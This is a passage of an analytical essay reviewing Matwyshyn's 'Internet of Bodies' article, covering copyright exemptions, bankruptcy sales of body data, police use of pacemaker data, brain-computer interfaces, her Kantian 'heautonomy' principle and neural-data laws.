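Copyright mostly affects people who want to inspect the code. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks on software, and the security researcher Jay Radcliffe told the Copyright Office that security experts had left as much as 40% of medical device code untested for fear of copyright law. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant temporary exemptions, allowed good-faith security research on consumer devices and implants, except implants that a patient was using or would use. Matwyshyn warns that this restriction might rule out some research, but the Librarian had removed it in October 2018, a year before her article appeared.

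The current exemption, renewed in 2024, covers software on any lawfully acquired device if researchers work in a setting designed to avoid harming people. Other exemptions let patients access data from their own medical devices and let owners break locks to repair them. These might help someone keep an abandoned implant running, if they could find parts and a technician who understood it.

Matwyshyn leaves open who owns the copyright in databases of body data. American copyright protects an original selection or arrangement of facts, but not the facts themselves, such as a heart rate. So a maker's power over the data comes mainly from its contracts and from storing the data on its servers.

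### What a bankrupt maker can sell

If a company has few physical assets, those contracts and that data may be the most valuable things it can offer its creditors. Jawbone, a maker of fitness trackers once worth $3 billion, went into liquidation in 2017. Matwyshyn imagines insurers buying a failed lens maker's contracts to monitor wearers and set premiums. Bankruptcy courts can approve a sale of personal data if the sale fits the company's privacy policy. They can also appoint a privacy ombudsman, but the ombudsman isn't necessarily an advocate for consumers, and judges sometimes refuse to appoint one. The FTC has intervened in a few cases, starting with the toy seller Toysmart in 2000, but it lacks the staff to intervene every time.

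Matwyshyn proposes reform in three steps:

1. **Collateral.** States would amend Article 9 of the UCC, which covers loans secured on property, to exclude databases of raw body data.
2. **A "phantom" security interest.** The bankruptcy trustee would have to give consumer protection the same weight as the claims of secured creditors. Consumers would in effect hold a security interest in their own data, meaning a claim on that particular asset. Lenders usually have to file a public notice to secure their place ahead of other creditors, but the consumers' interest would take effect automatically.
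3. **Fresh consent.** Each time control over the device contracts changed hands, the consumer would have to agree again. She could instead end the contract, have her data deleted and stop the tracking.

The first two steps are hard to combine. If Article 9 excludes body data, consumers can't hold an ordinary Article 9 interest in it, so legislators would have to create a new kind. A security interest also secures a debt, and Matwyshyn does not say what the company would owe. The first step also wouldn't prevent a sale, because a trustee can sell property that no lender has a claim on, and the proceeds go to other creditors.

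The bankruptcy of 23andMe, which began in March 2025, is a useful but imperfect test. The company held genetic data from the saliva samples of about 15 million customers, but no data from devices in their bodies, and nobody's health depended on its servers. More than two dozen states argued in court that the company needed each customer's express consent to sell the data. In June 2025 the judge approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, without requiring that consent. TTAM promised to honour the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data. About 1.9 million had already asked for deletion.

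Customers therefore got the deletion right from Matwyshyn's third step, but not the fresh consent. Deletion also helps someone who took a saliva test much more than someone who wears a lens. A customer who deletes her genetic profile loses access to some reports about her ancestry and health, while a wearer who refuses to let a new owner take over her lenses may again be left with an unsupported implant. She would probably gain more from a rule requiring the buyer to keep the service going for some years.

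### Lenders and police

Lenders may want body data even when the device's maker is financially healthy. Matwyshyn proposes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau treat any information that could affect a person's credit as credit information, whichever company holds it. Wearers would then have the same rights over this information as over credit reports, such as the right to dispute errors. Existing law covers reports on a person's "mode of living" when a credit bureau or similar company supplies them to lenders, but a device maker that reports only its own dealings with a customer can fall outside it. In December 2024 the bureau proposed applying the credit-reporting rules to many data brokers, mainly with financial data in mind, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

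Police already use body data. In a 2017 Ohio case, prosecutors charged a man with aggravated arson after a fire at his home. He said he had woken to the fire, packed a bag, broken a window and thrown the bag out. Police obtained a warrant for his pacemaker data, and a cardiologist told them his heart rate and rhythm at the time made the story "highly improbable". The judge admitted the data as evidence.

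Without a warrant, police could have tried to use the third-party doctrine, which says that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a company. Matwyshyn doubts that the doctrine suits such technology. She also asks whether body data is more like a fingerprint, which police can compel a suspect to give, or like testimony, which the Fifth Amendment protects. She leaves the answers to a later article.

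Matwyshyn cites a 2012 concurrence by Justice Sonia Sotomayor to show that the doctrine needs to change. She does not mention *Carpenter v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2018, sixteen months before her article came out. According to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), *Carpenter* established that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. The decision also displaced the 2016 appeals court ruling on such records that she cites.

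The Court went further on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant to get location data from Google. Such a warrant compels a company to identify the phones near a given place at a given time. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this was a search, even though Okello Chatrie had opted into Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Court also rejected the government's argument that a short period of tracking does not count as a search, according to the federal courts' Defender Services Office. The justices left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has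 reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026).

Kagan's reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to pacemaker data, since a patient has less choice about sending out heart data than a phone user has about location history. But both rulings concern location, and *Chatrie* leaves important questions to the lower courts, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). Neither ruling would by itself have kept the pacemaker data out of the Ohio case, because the police had a warrant.

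## Brain interfaces, freedom of thought and the article's reception

A two-way interface reads the brain by picking up electrical activity through electrodes, and software turns that activity into a command such as moving a cursor. It writes to the brain by sending small currents through electrodes, which change how nearby nerve cells fire. CorTec, a German company, has a patient whose implant does both. It stimulates his brain to help him recover movement after a stroke, and he has also used it to control a computer by thought. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the company said it knew of no earlier case of one implant doing both jobs for one patient.

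Two-way devices make up most of Matwyshyn's "body melded" generation, and she wrote in 2019 that the technology was perhaps less than a decade from maturity. Simple two-way implants already existed. Since 2013, the FDA has allowed NeuroPace to sell an epilepsy implant that detects the start of a seizure and responds with electrical pulses. Matwyshyn envisioned a more ambitious device that might one day let healthy people upload knowledge.

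The field was much smaller than some investors had hoped. Matwyshyn cited a forecast of a $27 billion market by 2023. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* cites a review that found only 67 people with implants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. Another review, with broader criteria, counted 214 patients. Elon Musk had said that his company Neuralink would start human tests in 2020, but it did not implant a device in a person until January 2024.

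The use of brain interfaces has grown quickly since then. Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants, and in November 2026 the FDA let it start a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. China is further ahead commercially. Its regulator registered an implant called NEO in March 2026, and a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial one in July, according to Liu's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026). By early December, about 120 people in China had lived with brain interfaces for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*.

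Most of the best-known implants only read brain activity. Neuralink's software decodes intended movements so that people with paralysis can control a computer, and NEO uses brain signals to operate an assistive device for the hand. Paradromics, a Texas company, announced in September 2026 that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used her implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone.

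Implants that write to the brain are cruder. Surgeons in Chicago have given a third blind patient an implant that stimulates the brain's visual area. The developers compare the result to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander, and users can't read or recognise a face with it, according to Laws (2026, *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*). Musk said on December 3, 2026 that Neuralink would soon implant its own device of this kind, Blindsight, in a person for the first time, according to zhangguanghua (2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

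All of these devices are for people with serious disabilities, and none writes to a healthy brain to enhance it. Paradromics still aims for enhancement, saying its platform is meant to "restore and enhance human capabilities". Matwyshyn's forecast runs until about 2029, but so far it looks more accurate for medical implants that read brain signals than for the two-way enhancement that worries her most.

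Security is a more immediate problem. Shryock (2026) reports in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* that in August 2026 the FDA agreed to let people in the Paradromics trial connect their own laptops, tablets and phones to the implant through the company's software, without FDA approval for each one. This makes the implant far more useful but gives attackers more devices to attack. Section 524B, the 2022 law on medical device security, applies when a company asks to sell a device, so it doesn't cover an implant still in trials.

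### From property to private deliberation

In Part II of her article, Matwyshyn asks what the law should protect when someone wears such a device. Legal scholars have often treated control over the body as a question of ownership, and she thinks this is a mistake. Lawyers describe property as a bundle of rights, including the rights to possess a thing, use it, exclude others from it, profit from it and dispose of it. Someone with a connected implant has a weak hold on most of these:

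- **Possession.** She has the hardware, but she only licenses the code that runs it.
- **Use.** The maker can change the device or end support for it, as in the "obsolescence through adhesion" of the eye implant hypothetical.
- **Exclusion.** The maker collects data for as long as the device works and may sell access to companies the wearer has never heard of. A patient who depends on the device can't just turn it off.
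- **Disposal.** In almost all cases, Matwyshyn writes, American law did not let her make the company delete her data. California has given consumers a deletion right since January 2020, and many other states have followed.

Matwyshyn's main objection to the property approach is about security. Owners and buyers are supposed to know what rights and risks they are trading, but an attacker may have secretly taken control of the device ("pwned" it, in hacker slang) from both the maker and the wearer. A compromised device can also endanger other people, so the wearer and the maker can't settle the matter between themselves.

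The argument shows that wearers have few property rights, but not that property law is the wrong tool. Tenants and borrowers also have only some property rights, and legislators could give wearers more. Ownership still has meaning when an attacker secretly controls a device, as it does when a theft goes undiscovered. The danger to other people is a better reason to look beyond property law, though the law already restricts what owners may do with dangerous things.

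Matwyshyn suspects that scholars turn to property because they want a strong legal basis for bodily autonomy. Legal writing usually traces autonomy to Immanuel Kant, for whom a free will acts on laws it gives itself. She argues that this freedom depends on an earlier, private process in which a person takes in information, reflects on it and decides what rules to follow. She calls this process heautonomy and says it happens inside a "metaphorical hermetically sealed self".

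A two-way brain interface could leak thoughts that the wearer never chose to express. Matwyshyn imagines a data breach that is literally a "brain dump". An attacker could also control what the interface writes to the brain, and that damage is harder to see. Suppose a woman has an implant that treats depression, and an attacker makes it lower her mood slightly whenever she reads about one candidate in an election. Nobody has threatened her or stopped her from speaking, and she still votes for the candidate she prefers, but the attacker has helped shape that preference.

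Matwyshyn then argues that free speech and elections are valuable partly because citizens can think privately before they speak or vote, so corrupting enough minds would also corrupt self-government. She concludes that protecting heautonomy should be the "animating legal principle" for the Internet of Bodies.

To affect a whole democracy, attackers would have to reach a great many voters this way, and only a small share of voters have an implant that stimulates the brain. Matwyshyn's standard is also too strict. She describes heautonomy as free of involuntary inputs and of influence pushed by others, but nobody thinks under those conditions. Advertising, arguments with friends and lack of sleep all affect what people decide. The treatment in the example is itself an outside influence on the woman's thinking, and it may well help her to deliberate. A workable principle would have to separate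 influences the woman has accepted from those that bypass her, and Matwyshyn doesn't say how.

### What Kant meant

Kant uses the word heautonomy in the introduction to the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), where he discusses how people can find order in nature's many particular laws. This is quite different from private deliberation. Kant thinks the mind supplies some very general laws, such as that every event has a cause, but these don't guarantee that the particular laws of chemistry or biology will fit together in a system people can grasp. A botanist sorting plants into species and genera has to assume that there is an order to find.

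Kant treats this assumption as a rule for investigating nature. In the sentence Matwyshyn quotes, judgment prescribes this rule "not to nature (autonomy), but to itself (heautonomy)." "Autonomy" here means giving laws to nature, not acting in public as a citizen. The sentence doesn't mention surveillance or other people's influence, and it doesn't make heautonomy a condition of moral freedom.

Matwyshyn's account of heautonomy as "self-self-governance" comes from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on Friedrich Schiller, the poet and philosopher, who adapted the word for his theory of beauty. In footnote 554, she says that Schiller's usage "materially differs" from Kant's. Yet she cites the same entry for the idea that heautonomy is unsurveilled, and for her statement that Kant called self-self-governance essential to freedom.

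The philosopher Juliet Floyd, whom Matwyshyn also cites, offers better support. She compares Kant's reflective judgment to the work of a judge in a hard case, who can't apply a rule mechanically and has to deliberate. An implant that damaged this ability would seriously threaten a person's freedom. Paul Guyer, another Kant scholar, has suggested that heautonomy might have been a good model for what Kant first called autonomy. Both points concern how a person judges, but they don't show that Kant thought judgment had to happen in private.

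Matwyshyn also argues that the third *Critique* suits the Internet of Bodies because it deals with aesthetics, and some people modify their bodies for aesthetic reasons. This argument uses "aesthetic" in two senses. Kant's analysis of what it means to judge something beautiful has little bearing on why someone would want a chip in their hand.

### Whether the principle needs Kant, and what rule it gives

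Matwyshyn's conclusion doesn't depend on Kant. People need to be able to think before they speak or vote, and a device that exposes or alters their thoughts can interfere with that. She draws on writers who make this case in more familiar terms. The legal scholar Neil Richards calls the protection people need while forming ideas "intellectual privacy," and First Amendment scholars have long argued that free speech means little without freedom of thought.

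Intellectual privacy deals better with a device that leaks thoughts than with one that changes them. Freedom of thought covers both, but the First Amendment restrains only the government. The most likely threats to someone with an implant are companies and criminals, and protection against them would have to come from legislation or injury lawsuits.

Matwyshyn doesn't propose any such rule in Part II. She asks for "legal structures capable of safeguarding heautonomy" but leaves open what they would be. One rule could require a brain implant to have an off switch that works without the internet. Another could forbid the maker to change how the implant stimulates the brain without the patient's agreement. A third could let people sue when someone manipulates their thinking but leaves them physically unharmed. This last rule would fill a gap in her forecast, which relies on courts' experience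 with bodily injury. Like someone whose data leaked, the voter in the example might have trouble proving that she had lost anything. Still, all three rules would follow as easily from freedom of thought as from heautonomy.

Matwyshyn ends Part II by asking whether the human body is something to preserve or an old operating system waiting for an upgrade. She proposes a "spectrum of technohumanity" with at least five positions. In a footnote she describes the two ends, a human being with mechanical extensions and "AI simulation theory", but she leaves the positions in between to a companion essay inspired by the sociologist Bruno Latour, *The Internet of Latour's Things*. She also leaves to that essay what she calls perhaps the hardest question for law, which is how to govern people who disagree about where to stop. The essay was an unpublished manuscript in 2019, and it is unclear whether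 it was ever published.

### Neural data and mental integrity

Legislators have since written rules for brain devices, mostly about the data.

| Law or text | Main rule | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Companies need consent to process neural data that they use to identify people | Data |
| California, 2024 | Consumers can tell companies to limit their use of neural data | Data |
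| Montana, 2025 | Companies need express consent to collect or use neural data | Data |
| Connecticut, in force since July 2026 | Companies need consent to process data from the brain and spinal cord | Data |
| MIND Act, US Senate bill, 2025 | The FTC would study neural data and recommend rules | Mainly data, though the study would also look at manipulation |
| Chile's constitution, amended 2021 | Legislation must protect brain activity and the information that comes from it | Data and integrity |
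| UNESCO recommendation, November 2025 | Governments should protect mental privacy, mental integrity and freedom of thought | Data and integrity, but not binding |

The state laws would help someone whose EEG headband sends brain data to an advertiser. They do less for people with implants, because they generally exempt much of the data collected in medical care and clinical trials. They also don't address writing to the brain, so an attacker who changed the voter's stimulation without collecting any information would not break their data rules.

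However, the attacker would very probably be committing a federal crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who damage computers without authorisation, and it lists interference with medical treatment among the harms that can make the offence more serious. American law thus partly protects the integrity of thought by protecting the device. The bigger gap arises when a maker alters a patient's stimulation under terms she has accepted, since the maker can argue that she authorised the change.

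Chile's amendment is closest to what Matwyshyn wanted, because it covers brain activity as well as data. Its best-known test was about data, however. In 2023 the country's Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. UNESCO's recommendation is broader but does not bind governments. It also advises against non-therapeutic use of neurotechnology on children, which is relevant to the classroom headbands in Matwyshyn's article.

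### How others have used the article

Other writers have adopted Matwyshyn's name for the field, and often her three generations, much more readily than her arguments. RAND used the name in its 2020 report but wrote its own definition, which covers devices that can communicate with a network and that either collect health or biometric data or can alter the body's function. RAND discussed security, privacy and autonomy at length and recommended stronger federal data protection, but did not build on heautonomy.

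Lawmakers have not adopted Matwyshyn's generations of devices as legal categories, and the state neural-data laws apply based on what a device measures. The World Economic Forum's 2020 report on the Internet of Bodies also used different categories, sorting devices by whether they are medical and whether they are invasive.

The most substantial use of the article is in European law. In *Internet of Bodies: Digital Content Directive, and Beyond* (2021), Cristina Amato, a professor of comparative law at the University of Brescia, adopts the three generations, renaming the third "body embedded", and the concepts of technohumanity and heautonomy. She finds that the EU's 2019 directive on digital content does not adequately protect people who use such devices. The directive makes sellers liable for faulty digital products, but not for injuries those products cause. It also lets buyers decline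 updates or expressly agree to a product that falls below the normal standard, which may be acceptable for a fitness tracker but is dangerous for a device inside the body. The usual remedies are also a poor fit, since a price reduction is little use to someone with a defective implant. The directive does not cover devices that health professionals prescribe or provide.

Amato therefore turns to product liability and safety law. This supports Matwyshyn's view that injury will drive the law, at least in Europe, though it doesn't test her forecast for American courts. Amato also applies heautonomy to the directive's rules, which let sellers modify digital products on certain conditions. The rules are based on the assumption that users can make free and informed choices, which Amato doubts in a market that may already have weakened their heautonomy. Her footnote on Kant describes heautonomy as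 a law that guides judgment in reflecting on nature. This is closer to Kant's meaning than Matwyshyn's account is, but Amato doesn't mention the difference. She can cite the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights for legal support, since it already protects mental integrity and freedom of thought by name.

Atchley (2022), then a third-year law student at Lincoln Memorial University, accepts Matwyshyn's conclusion in *The Internet-of-Bodies/Human Mind Unification* but replaces her key word. He quotes her closing argument with "[inner thought]" in place of "heautonomy", and the passage still reads well. He also says that she wants to protect "personal autonomy and decisional privacy", meaning freedom to make one's own choices without interference. This blurs her point, since she had argued that autonomy was not a deep enough principle. His practical proposals, such as collecting less data and keeping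 connected devices on separate networks, come mostly from another scholar, Laura DeNardis. He repeats the prediction about software liability only as background to his argument about privacy.

Direct criticism of the article is scarce. Amato and Atchley both build on Part II without challenging its reading of Kant, and few other scholars have closely tested the article's liability forecast. The debate over brain devices has mostly used different terms from Matwyshyn's. In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed new human rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Campaigners for these "neurorights" helped bring about the laws in Chile and Colorado.
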